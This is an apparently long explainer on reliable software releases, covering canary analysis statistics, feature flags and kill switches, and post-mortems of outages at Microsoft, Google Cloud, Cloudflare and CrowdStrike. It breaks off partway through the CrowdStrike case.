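Three conditions coincided on 12 November. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft first attributed to an unrelated issue the day before and later to planned maintenance. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams caused its traffic to move automatically from a separate gateway system to the one Exchange Online uses. Some servers began to fail during this period. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft says the gateway would normally have coped with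 all three together, and that they caused an outage only because of the defect.

Microsoft's traffic management then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, it sent that server's users to servers that were still working. This is normally the right response, but all of those servers had the July update too, and the extra load made them more likely to lock up.

As servers fail, the load on the rest rises quickly. If 14% of servers are out and the traffic is spread evenly, each remaining server carries 16% more than usual. If a fifth of those then fail, the others each carry 45% more than usual, even without the traffic from Teams. More than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. With four fifths of the servers gone, each remaining server would have to carry five times its normal load.

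Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into separate *capacity units* in different regions, but another fault, which the preliminary report did not explain, let the failure spread between them. Exchange Online couldn't follow Teams to the other gateway system because, Office Watch reports, it is too large.

Restarting servers didn't help for long, since the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't work either, because the faulty update was months old. Fifteen hours after the outage began, engineers started rolling out a fix that returned the code to its earlier state. They brought the servers back in batches, beginning in the Asia-Pacific region.

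Microsoft would have had to keep the update on a small share of its servers from July until November to catch this defect by waiting. That would have limited the damage, because if only 5% of the servers had received the update, users on those servers could have moved to the others. But no company can hold back every update for four months, especially security fixes.

Load tests on the newest hardware would have been an easier way to look for the defect. Engineers can also give a canary more production traffic than its usual share, for example 150% of it, to see how it would cope if other servers failed. A canary under normal load can look healthy even if the new version can no longer handle an emergency. A heavier load might have exposed Microsoft's defect in July, though the changed mix of traffic after Teams moved may also have mattered.

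Microsoft's planned repairs are mainly meant to stop an overload from spreading. WinFuture's *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026) reports that the company intends to change how it distributes traffic by the end of 2026 and to keep automatic moves of Teams traffic within a region. By the end of March 2027, it plans to give different services their own gateway capacity, so that a surge in Teams traffic can no longer take down email.

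## Deciding whether the canary is healthy

Once a canary is handling real requests, engineers have to judge whether the new version is doing worse than the old one. They can compare graphs, but Kaul and Phillips warn in *Introducing Kayenta* that people struggle to tell real problems from noise and can't compare hundreds of measurements several times a day. Large companies therefore use software that runs statistical tests on chosen measurements, or *metrics*, and reports whether the canary passed.

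### Choosing metrics

A good metric stays steady while the service is healthy and changes sharply when it isn't. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), which describes the system Google uses, reports that such metrics are surprisingly rare. Google advises teams to rank metrics by how well they reveal problems users would notice, and to use no more than about a dozen.

For the online shop's checkout, the list would probably start with crashes, failed requests and *latency*, the time a request takes. Processor use would come lower, because customers can't tell whether a server is 40% or 50% busy. Engineers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off for such differences.

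Even a count of failed requests can be misleading. A server returns the code 404 when someone asks for a page that doesn't exist, which may happen because the new version lost the page or because somebody posted a mistyped link on a busy forum. Google suggests leaving 404s out of the canary's error count and having a separate program check that important pages still load.

Some faults cause no errors. If a new version hides the "Pay" button on certain phones, the server receives fewer requests and answers all of them correctly. A drop in a business measure, such as orders per hundred visits to the checkout, would reveal the problem. Netflix similarly counts how many films and programmes start playing after viewers press play. But a shop gets far fewer orders than requests, so a change in orders takes longer to detect.

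Google recommends using only the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, in the first small stage, and adding subtler metrics as the canary grows. The period a metric covers also matters. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the team looks at errors over the past hour, half of that hour comes from before the canary started.

### Why a control group is better than a before-and-after comparison

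Suppose the shop updates every server on Monday morning and the error rate doubles. The new version may be at fault, but the payment company may also be having problems, or Monday's customers may behave differently from Sunday's. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because many metrics change with time. If the shop leaves some servers on the old version, the payment company's problems and Monday's customers affect both groups of servers, so any difference between their error rates is more likely to come from the update.

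*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes faults that appeared on more than 200 clusters of machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, around the time of an operating system update. Defective firmware was causing the faults, which had begun before the update. Anyone who counted only the faults after the update would have wrongly blamed the update.

The control group has to match the canary in everything except the software version. A server that has been running for weeks keeps frequently used data in fast memory, so a newly started canary looks slow by comparison. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the deployment tool Spinnaker, recommends starting new servers with the old version at the same time as the canary and giving both groups the same amount and type of traffic. Kaul and Phillips say each group typically has three servers.

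To test this arrangement, engineers can run the same version in both groups, so that any alarm is false. Davidovich and Chamley recommend these "A-A tests" in *Canary analysis*. They also suggest trying a version known to be bad, since a check that never fails anything would pass every A-A test.

A fair comparison can still give the wrong answer if the canary is unlike the rest of the fleet, for instance because only employees or free customers have received the change. Unusual machines also distort the results when the canary is small. If one of three canary servers sits on an overloaded part of the network, a third of the canary's data is bad for reasons unrelated to the new version.

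The canary and control groups usually share a database. If the new version sends it ten times as many queries, the database slows down for both groups, so comparing them may show no difference. Google therefore advises teams to check absolute limits too, such as the service level objective.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service

By 2018, Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on testing changes before rollout, still lists it among the main systems that compare a canary with a baseline.

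A separate rollout tool installs the new version on part of the service and requests a verdict from CAS, which never changes production itself. The request lists the programs in the canary and control groups and the period to compare. It can also refer to settings written by the team. If the request has no end time, CAS sets the waiting time, and in practice it needs at least five minutes of data.

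The evaluation then has five steps:

1. CAS turns general instructions into exact queries. "Fetch the error rate" might become the error rates of three particular canary programs and ten control programs.
2. For each metric, it fetches the measurements from both groups.
3. It applies a statistical test to each pair and records a pass or a fail. Some are textbook tests, and others imitate how a person would compare two graphs.
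4. It disregards failures that are normal for this program.
5. It returns FAIL if any other check has failed, and PASS if none has. If the monitoring systems were down and it could not decide, it returns NONE.

A PASS means the canary is not meaningfully worse than the control, which may itself be unhealthy. CAS omits any measure of confidence because its developers wanted one central system to decide what counts as a failure, instead of leaving each rollout tool to interpret a probability.

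One request to evaluate a canary can cover several comparisons. A new version of a website's front end might send bad requests to the back-end programs that serve it, so a team can compare the old and new front ends and also the back ends that serve each one.

Step 4 exists because most engineers aren't statisticians and don't know what thresholds to set. CAS runs dozens of tests and learns from earlier releases which ones a program normally passes. Suppose a test fails whenever memory use differs by more than 1%, but the program's memory use often varies by 3%. The test will have failed in many harmless releases, so CAS disregards the result.

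This learning can be dangerous, because an engineer who thinks an alarm is false may keep retrying the release, and after enough attempts CAS will treat a real fault as normal. CAS is also most lenient when a metric has no history. It can be too strict as well. If a new version takes twice as long per request because it does a much better job, CAS may raise the alarm separately in every location, because it relies on each location's own history.

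Davidovič and Beyer found that checking a few good metrics works much better than checking every metric a service can report. One reason may be that each added test is another chance for a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a healthy canary, and any failure stops the release, ten independent tests will stop about 40% of healthy releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Teams that aimed for perfectly accurate settings also blocked acceptable releases.

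False alarms can lead to outages if engineers stop trusting the verdicts. Engineers have sometimes dismissed a correct FAIL from CAS and released a broken version, so CAS's developers made it explain its verdicts in plain language and with graphs.

Meta had the same trouble with its own system. KL and colleagues report that engineers stopped investigating alarms because most were false. Some thresholds were too tight, some canaries were too small, and some checks reacted to faults in other teams' services. Meta then built a tool that lets engineers test a new check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught and how often it would have raised a false alarm. Over a year, such improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Most teams never changed the default checks, so improving those helped more than improving any one team's custom checks.

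### Netflix's Kayenta

Netflix and Google released Kayenta, a free tool based on Netflix's internal canary system, in 2018. It leaves more decisions to the team than CAS does.

Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the default method. For each metric, Kayenta applies the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Kayenta flags the metric only if the test finds a difference at 98% confidence and that difference is larger than the team allows.

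A very noisy metric can pass even when the canary looks bad. In one of Spinnaker's examples, latency rises by 23%, above the team's limit of 20%, but the canary passes because the measurements vary too much to be sure of the rise. A pass can mean that the versions perform equally well or that there was not enough evidence to show a difference.

Kayenta then calculates the percentage of metrics that passed in each group and combines these percentages into a score from 0 to 100. Spinnaker suggests requiring a score of at least 95 to pass and stopping the canary immediately if the score falls below 75. If the shop puts 20 metrics in one group and only the error rate fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes. To prevent this, the team can mark the error rate as critical, so that a serious failure there sets the score to zero.

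Missing data can also mislead. Many programs report errors only when errors occur, so a team may set Kayenta to count missing values as zero. But a canary that crashes and reports nothing would then appear to have no errors, so the team also needs a metric that must always have data, such as the number of requests handled.

| | Canary Analysis Service | Kayenta |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | part of the running service | usually fresh servers with the old version |
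| Acceptable differences | learned from past releases, unless the team sets them | set by the team |
| One failed metric | fails the canary, unless that failure is normal | lowers the score, or fails the canary if critical |
| Result | PASS, FAIL or NONE | pass, marginal or fail |
| Data needed | at least five minutes | at least 50 measurements per metric |

With one measurement a minute, Kayenta needs 50 minutes of data. Spinnaker suggests starting with three runs of an hour each.

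### How many requests are enough

The number of requests a canary needs depends mainly on how small a problem the team wants to detect. Suppose the shop's old version fails 0.1% of requests and the team wants to detect a rise to 0.2%. They choose a 5% significance level, so a healthy canary has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

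A standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, n is about 23,500. If the service gets 100 requests a second, a 1% canary receives one a second and needs about 6.5 hours to reach n. A 5% canary needs 78 minutes.

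| New version's error rate | Requests per group | Time for a 1% canary | Time for a 5% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 30 | 30 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1% | about 1,060 | 18 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 6.5 hours | 78 minutes |
| 0.11% | about 1.65 million | 19 days | 4 days |

A tiny canary is enough to catch a severe failure, but few teams can wait for enough data to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. Regressions this small can add up over many releases even if every canary passes.

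The team could finish the comparison sooner by using the other 99% of traffic as the control. By the same formula, the 1% canary would then need about 15,700 requests, or 4.4 hours. But the servers handling the other traffic would have been running longer than the canary, which makes the comparison less fair.

The formula also treats every request as independent. If one customer's card fails and she tries ten times, the canary records ten failures, all from the same customer. The real wait may therefore be longer.

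The shop's rule in the previous section required 50 refunds before moving on. Even if all 50 succeed, the new version could still have a fault that affects some refunds. The *rule of three* puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n independent trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

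The rule holds because, if the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The shop's 50 good refunds are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The team would need 3,000 successful refunds in a row to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

### Checking more than once

A team that has calculated a wait of 6.5 hours won't want to wait that long if the canary is obviously failing, so engineers tend to run the test every few minutes and stop as soon as it indicates a problem. Statisticians call this *peeking*. It produces many false alarms because the measured difference between two identical versions fluctuates randomly, and each check is another chance to mistake a temporary rise for a real problem.

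Netflix found its developers repeatedly checking the results of Kayenta's tests. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 per group, at the 5% level. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 simulations, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did so in 64. Their *sequential test*, which is designed for repeated checking, raised none.

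The Netflix method compares whole distributions instead of averages. For example, the average delay between pressing play and seeing the film start can stay the same while the longest delays get worse, which hurts viewers with slow connections most. For each version, the test plots a curve showing the share of plays that started within each possible delay, with a band of uncertainty around it. If the canary's band falls entirely below the current version's band at any delay, the canary fails.

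An ordinary band is wide enough for a single check. After n measurements, it extends this far on either side of the curve:

**√[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]**

Here α is the accepted chance that the true curve lies outside the band. The sequential test uses a wider band, which has to contain the true curve at every check, however many there are:

**0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) ÷ n]**

With 10,000 measurements and α at 5%, the ordinary band extends 1.4 percentage points either way, and the sequential band extends 2.8. Halving the sequential band takes roughly four times as much data. The wider sequential band lets engineers check the results after every measurement and stop a bad release immediately. For a healthy release, the test ends when it can rule out any difference larger than the team's chosen tolerance.

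Lindon and colleagues describe two faulty releases of Netflix's app. One lengthened the delay before playback, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. The other had a bug that stopped playback on several types of device. The test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds, while Netflix's existing tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. Both cases are successes, so they don't show how often the method misses a fault in practice.

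The test for successful starts assumes that they arrive at a steady rate. That is reasonable over 11 seconds but not over a day, which the test might need for a rarely used device. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, by Lindon and Malek, describes a test that allows for changing traffic. It works because, if two equally large groups run equally good versions, each error is equally likely to come from either group at any time of day.

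### Do canaries prevent outages?

Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this figure without saying how Waze calculated it. It is an informed opinion from people with a reason to be optimistic, since Davidovich worked at Waze, Chamley worked at Google Cloud, and their article promotes a tool that Google helped to build. Waze was still testing the canary process they describe, and a person had to approve each result.

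Better estimates of CAS's benefit are hard to make because nobody can measure an outage that didn't happen. Davidovič and Beyer write that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a post-mortem, and that teams without it have noticeably more of them. But teams that adopt CAS may also be more careful in other ways. Google considered an experiment in which CAS would let some failing canaries through, but decided that too many other things affect the size of an outage for the result to be clear. Instead, it looked for large past outages that CAS could have caught with an extra feature. This helps estimate how useful a new feature might be, but doesn't measure the benefit of the existing system.

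Newer work has not filled the gap. KL and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Meta's checks prevent "a significant number" of serious incidents each year, but gave no figure.

Azure has published more detail about Gandalf, which monitors its cloud for faults and identifies which of more than 300 rollouts a day caused them. One part looks for problems in the hour after a deployment, when most catastrophic ones appear. Another searches 30 days of data for slower ones, such as one that engineers could detect only after 32 hours. For the software that runs customers' virtual machines, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in eight months. About one in 13 of its alarms were for harmless rollouts, and no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Li and colleagues' figures are more useful than Waze's estimate because they cover both false alarms and missed faults. But they don't show how many of the 155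 failures Azure's engineers would have caught without Gandalf, or how much damage the others would have done.

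## Feature flags and kill switches

When a canary fails, rolling back the new version removes its good changes along with the faulty one. A feature flag lets engineers turn off only the faulty change and keep the new version running. *Shipping features to production just got easier with new feature flags* (Chioasca, 2026), which announces a Google Cloud flag service, recommends using flags as kill switches in this way.

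A flag also turns a feature on for particular customers, while a canary server handles whichever requests reach it. If one of the online shop's 12 servers has the new version, a shopper may see an estimated delivery date on one page but not on the next. With a flag, the feature stays either on or off for her across pages.

### How a flag works

In the code, a flag is an ordinary `if` statement. The shop's might look like this:

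```
if (flagIsOn("delivery-date", customer.id, false)) {
    showDeliveryDate();
} else {
    showOldCheckout();
}
```

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, advises keeping the check in the checkout code separate from the *toggle router*, the function that decides whether the feature is on. Here the router is `flagIsOn`, which takes the flag's name, the customer's ID and a default answer, `false`, to use if it can't find the setting. The team can then change who gets the feature without changing the checkout code.

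To show the delivery date to 5% of customers, the router has to pick the same 5% every time. Unleash's *Stickiness* explains how one flag tool does this. The tool joins the customer's ID to the flag's name and runs the result through a *hash function*, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The customer gets the feature if this number, which lies between 0 and 100, is no higher than the rollout percentage.

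Suppose customer 48213 is assigned the number 37 for a percentage rollout. She sees the old checkout when the rollout is at 5% or 25%, and the new one at 50%, because 37 is below 50. Raising the percentage adds customers without removing any. If the team cuts the rollout to 0% after a fault and later returns it to 25%, the same customers get the feature again, so those who encountered the fault are also the first to try the fixed version.

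Because the hash includes the flag's name, each customer has a different number for each flag. Otherwise the customers with the lowest numbers would get every new feature first, and it would be hard to tell which feature caused their complaints.

A percentage rollout is usually one rule in a list. The shop might turn the delivery date on for all staff, then for 10% of business accounts, and leave it off for everyone else. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* warns that a broad rule near the top of the list can prevent later rules from ever running. It also suggests hashing the account's ID instead of the user's when everyone in a company should get a feature together. If the program doesn't supply an ID, Unleash picks a random number, so the page may change each time the customer reloads it.

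### How the setting reaches the servers

A flag's setting is simplest to keep in a file installed with the program, but changing the setting then usually means another deployment. Many companies move their settings into a database with an admin page, where operations staff and product managers can change them. Hodgson describes a further step, specialized stores that notify every server when a setting changes.

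Commercial flag services work in a similar way. A small library inside the shop's program downloads the rules and keeps a copy. It receives changes over an open connection (*streaming*) or checks for them at intervals (*polling*). If it checks every 30 seconds, a kill switch can take up to 30 seconds to reach a server.

A flag library also has to work when the flag service is unreachable. OpenFeature, an open standard for flag libraries, requires the library to return the default value set in the code if its source of settings isn't ready or has failed. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation* adds that the library should never make the application fail.

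On 10 July 2026, flag delivery at LaunchDarkly, a large flag service, failed more often than usual. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) told customers to expect their programs to use the last known settings if they had a stored copy, and the defaults in the code if they didn't. Some programs stopped trying to reconnect, and their owners had to restart them before they could receive changes again.

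Falling back to the default can also cause a fault. Suppose the delivery date has been on for everyone for six months, but the default in the code is still `false`. A server that starts while the flag service is down has no stored copy of the flag's value, so it shows the old checkout, which nobody has tested for months. The team can avoid this by changing the default to `true` once the rollout is complete, or by deleting the flag.

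### Lifetimes and owners

Teams use feature flags for several purposes, and Hodgson argues that managing them all the same way causes trouble. He sorts flags into categories that differ mainly in how long a flag should last and how often its value changes.

| Type | Example in the shop | Lifetime | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release flag | hides the delivery date until it is ready | a week or two, or longer if it waits for a launch | developers |
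| Experiment | compares two wordings of the "Pay" button | hours or weeks | product managers |
| Permission | shows invoices to business accounts only | years | product or sales staff |
| Kill switch | removes product recommendations under heavy load | often indefinite | operations staff |

An experiment has to run long enough to produce a clear result, but if it runs for months, other changes to the site may distort that result. Changing the percentage of users who see each version partway through can also invalidate the statistics. A kill switch can be worth keeping even if it goes unused for a year.

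A flag can change type. Hodgson gives the example of a shop's recommendations panel, which starts behind a release flag, becomes an experiment to see whether it raises revenue, and ends up behind a switch that lets operations staff turn it off during busy periods. Teams should record each change, because otherwise a developer clearing out old release flags might delete a switch that operations staff still rely on.

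### What flags cost

Each flag gives the program two possible behaviours, and flags can affect each other. For example, the shop might have one flag for delivery dates and another for gift wrapping, which adds a day to delivery. Each feature passes its own tests, but with both flags on, the checkout shows a delivery date that is a day too early for wrapped presents.

Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, counted about 12,000 active flags in Office. They put the number of combinations to test at about 72 million, which counts only pairs of flags (12,000 × 11,999 ÷ 2). The full set of flags can be turned on or off in 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with more than 3,600 digits.

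Hodgson considers testing combinations of flags manageable because most flags don't interact. He recommends testing the settings customers are about to get, the same settings with the new features off, and perhaps all flags on. Schröder and colleagues object that Office has hundreds of interdependent flags, and that untested interactions between them have repeatedly caused bugs. Both can be right, since a few hundred of Office's 12,000 flags is a small share but too many for anyone to remember.

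Schröder and colleagues found the dependent flags by analyzing logs, because Office records every time it checks a flag. If it checks flag B soon after flag A, but only when A is on, then B probably depends on A. More than 90% of the relationships this method reported were real. Testers can concentrate on those combinations. The method would miss the gift-wrapping fault, though, because the shop checks both flags every time and the conflict is in the date it calculates.

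Old flags increase the number of possible combinations of flag settings, and teams are slow to remove them. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags in two large open-source projects.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Median lifetime | 734 days | 185 days |
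| Active flags older than any removed flag | 8 | 25 |

A typical flag lasts about six releases in both Kubernetes and GitLab, but this takes longer in Kubernetes because it releases about four times a year and GitLab releases monthly. The Kubernetes counts include about 210 flags that developers only re-sorted or rewrote in a new format, which the method records as both removed and added. Without them, the share of Kubernetes flags removed falls from 74% to about 60%. An earlier study by Hoyos and colleagues, summarized in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), found that 12 Python projects removed flags faster, with 75% gone within 49 weeks.

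Teams know that old flags are a problem but put off removing them. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) describes how the messaging company Slack makes developers set a deletion date for each new flag and alerts them if they miss it. Other teams create clean-up tasks, but one practitioner admitted that the time to do them is "always next week".

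The delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 feature flags and adds about 2,300 a month, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026). Engineers there estimate that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours, so removing as many as they add would take 2,300 to 4,600 hours a month. Unused flags can also be dangerous because someone may accidentally turn old code back on. The trading firm Knight Capital did this and lost about $460 million.

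DoorDash now uses AI agents to remove some feature flags. The agents look up each flag's current setting in production, since the default in the code may be different, and an engineer confirms which behaviour to keep. The agents then edit the code and run the tests. Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 as they were and 14 after small revisions, at an average cost of $4.79. In the other five, the agents missed pieces of dead code in long chains of functions. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 removals, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a bug rate of up to about 6%.

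Flags are also a second way to change how production systems behave. A new version of a program may go through tests, a canary and several regions before it reaches every server, while a flag can within seconds change what all the servers do. Hodgson therefore prefers to keep flag settings with the code and deploy them together, unless someone needs to change them quickly.

A configuration change that mistakenly turned off a flag caused an outage in Google's cloud on 19 May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). The flag controlled how the service that rents out virtual machines reported the state of each machine. The change spread rapidly because checks that should have forced a gradual rollout did not run. Cheap "Spot" machines, which Google can reclaim at short notice, got stuck while shutting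 down, and the backlog slowed requests to create or delete other machines.

The outage lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Reversing the change took only 26 minutes, but engineers did not start until more than six hours after the first alert. Engineers can reverse a flag quickly only after they identify which one to change.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Three weeks later, Google had a larger outage because of code that had no feature flag. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report.

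Programs use Google's services by sending requests to its APIs. A program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. It runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database there. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy changes to every region almost instantly.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and installed it region by region. The rollout showed no problems because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. The code also had no error handling for missing data.

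At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone added such a policy with some fields accidentally left blank. The policy reached every region within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Requests to Google's APIs failed around the world. Google Workspace (2025) lists ten affected products, including Gmail, Docs and Meet.

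Google had prepared a kill switch, which it calls a "red button", for the new check. Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the red button ready about 25 minutes into the incident and finished rolling it out at 40 minutes, whereas the faulty policy had spread just as widely in seconds.

Smaller regions then began to recover, but the restart overloaded us-central1, a large region in Iowa, because many copies of Service Control started at once and requested their policies from the same database. Programs normally avoid this with *randomized exponential backoff*, which means waiting a random time after each failure and doubling the maximum wait each time. If 1,000 programs retry every second, the database gets 1,000 requests a second, but only about 31 if each program waits a random time of up to 32 seconds. Service Control had no such delay,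 so engineers limited how many copies could start and sent some of the load to other databases. Full recovery in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because the outage had also disabled Google's status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, considers the lack of a gradual rollout the most embarrassing part of the incident report. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) calls it puzzling that the change had a red button but no feature flag, since engineers usually build red buttons on top of flags.

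Google believes that a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers, because the company turns flags on gradually, starting with its own internal projects. But the new check could run without trouble until someone created a policy of the new kind. The flag would have helped if someone had tried out such a policy while only a few projects had the new check. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere by 12 June, the blank fields would still have crashed Service Control.

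Google promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, spread policy data gradually, and add the missing backoff. It also plans to make Service Control *fail open*, so that if one check breaks, requests go through without it.

### The Cloudflare outage of December 2025

In Google's outage the kill switch was slow. At Cloudflare six months later, the kill switch caused the outage.

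In early December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly discovered security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall inspects the contents of incoming requests, and engineers wanted it to read up to 1 MB of each one instead of 128 KB. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the engineers released this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they decided to turn it off.

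Staff used a kill switch that disables misbehaving firewall rules. The switch gets its instructions from a global configuration system, which sends each change to every server within seconds. Staff had used the switch several times before, and they followed the written procedure.

The tool relied on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules and stores the results. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of this type. The switch correctly skipped the rule, so there were no results. Later code still tried to read them because the rule's action was "execute", and it failed with an error. This bug had been in the code for years.

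The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. The reversal also took about a minute to spread. For those 25 minutes, nearly every request failed for customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. In a later post (2025), Cloudflare gave the figure as 28% of applications.

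Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system designed to improve reliability caused the damage. Engineers may also have been less wary because they were only switching off an internal tool that customers never used. If they had tried the switch on 1% of servers first, about 28% of requests to those servers would have failed, and they would have noticed almost immediately.

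### What a kill switch needs

Cloudflare had used its kill switch successfully before, but only on other types of rule. Operators therefore need to test a switch in production on each kind of thing it might have to stop, and test it again when the surrounding code changes. The easiest way is to use it routinely. One online retailer that Hodgson advised turned off many non-essential features just before popular products went on sale, to save capacity. Doing so would also have revealed any switch that no longer worked.

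The switch also has to work when the code it controls is broken. If a program crashes at startup, the switch helps only if the program reads it before reaching the faulty code. The services the switch depends on must be working too. LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving* describes how the AWS outage of October 2025, which began with DynamoDB, left some customers unable to log in and change their flags. A company that ran on AWS might have been unable to turn off a struggling feature during that outage.

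LaunchDarkly then made the problem worse while trying to reduce the load on its website. A change sent traffic along an old route with empty caches, the libraries in customers' programs kept retrying, and about 99% of connections from servers failed. Streaming in the United States recovered only around midnight. A company can protect itself by keeping a second way to set its most important switches, such as a file on its own servers.

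Speed is harder to get right, because a switch that reaches every server in seconds can also break every server in seconds. A short trial on a few servers is usually worth the delay. Suppose the shop gets a million requests an hour and a faulty feature makes 20% of them fail. During a one-minute trial of the kill switch, about 3,300 more requests fail. If the switch itself is faulty and makes every request fail for 25 minutes, about 417,000 fail. On average, the trial reduces the number of failed requests if it would catch a fault that bad in more than about one use in 125.

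Finally, someone has to decide in advance what the system should do when a feature is turned off. Turning off product recommendations leaves an empty space on the page. Turning off a quota check lets some customers use more than they have paid for, which Google could accept for a few hours. But turning off a fraud check lets thieves place orders, and turning off a cache may send so many requests to the database that it fails. In those cases, the shop might hold new orders for review or switch to an older, simpler check. Hodgson suggests giving each flag a plain description of its effects, so that engineers don't have to guess from a name like `basic-rec-algo` during an outage.

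## Configuration and content updates that skip staged rollout

Google and Cloudflare release new code in stages, but the faulty policy that crashed Google's Service Control and the kill-switch command that broke Cloudflare's firewall both reached every server within seconds. Many firms stage their code releases but not their configuration and content updates. The online shop might take three days to roll out a new checkout page, yet send a new price list or set of fraud rules to all 12 servers at once.

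### Why firms send data everywhere at once

Data can crash a server because it determines which parts of the installed code run, as Google found with its blank policy fields. Engineers still tend to see configuration and content files as less dangerous than code, since a file such as a price list contains no instructions.

Some of these files are also urgent. A firewall rule that blocks a new attack is most useful in the first hours, before customers have patched the vulnerability that the attack exploits.

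Some updates are too frequent for a normal rollout. Cloudflare generates one of its files every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each version went through a four-day rollout, 1,152 versions would be rolling out at the same time.

A fast delivery system can encourage teams to skip staged rollout. Cloudflare customers who block an attacker's address expect the block to work immediately, so the company built Quicksilver, which delivers a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. In its December 2025 repair plan, Cloudflare explains that its own teams also used Quicksilver for internal settings. New settings did not have to pass the several checks that new software did on its way to the whole network.

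### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which protects companies' computers against attacks through a program called a *sensor* that runs on each computer. Part of the sensor works in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and loads early when the computer starts so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read invalid memory, but if kernel software does so, the whole computer crashes and shows a blue screen.

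CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. *Rapid Response Content*, which contains rules for recognizing attackers' behaviour, had no staged rollout. CrowdStrike sent it to computers in "channel files", regardless of which sensor version the customer had chosen. Computers on an older version could therefore still crash if that version was 7.11 or later.

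CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a rule crashed the computers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor 7.11 with a template for a new kind of rule. These rules concerned *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers can abuse. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
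2. CrowdStrike tested the template and sent out four rules based on it in March and April. All of them had a *wildcard* in the 21st field, meaning that any value would match, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also used wildcards there.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more rules. One had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
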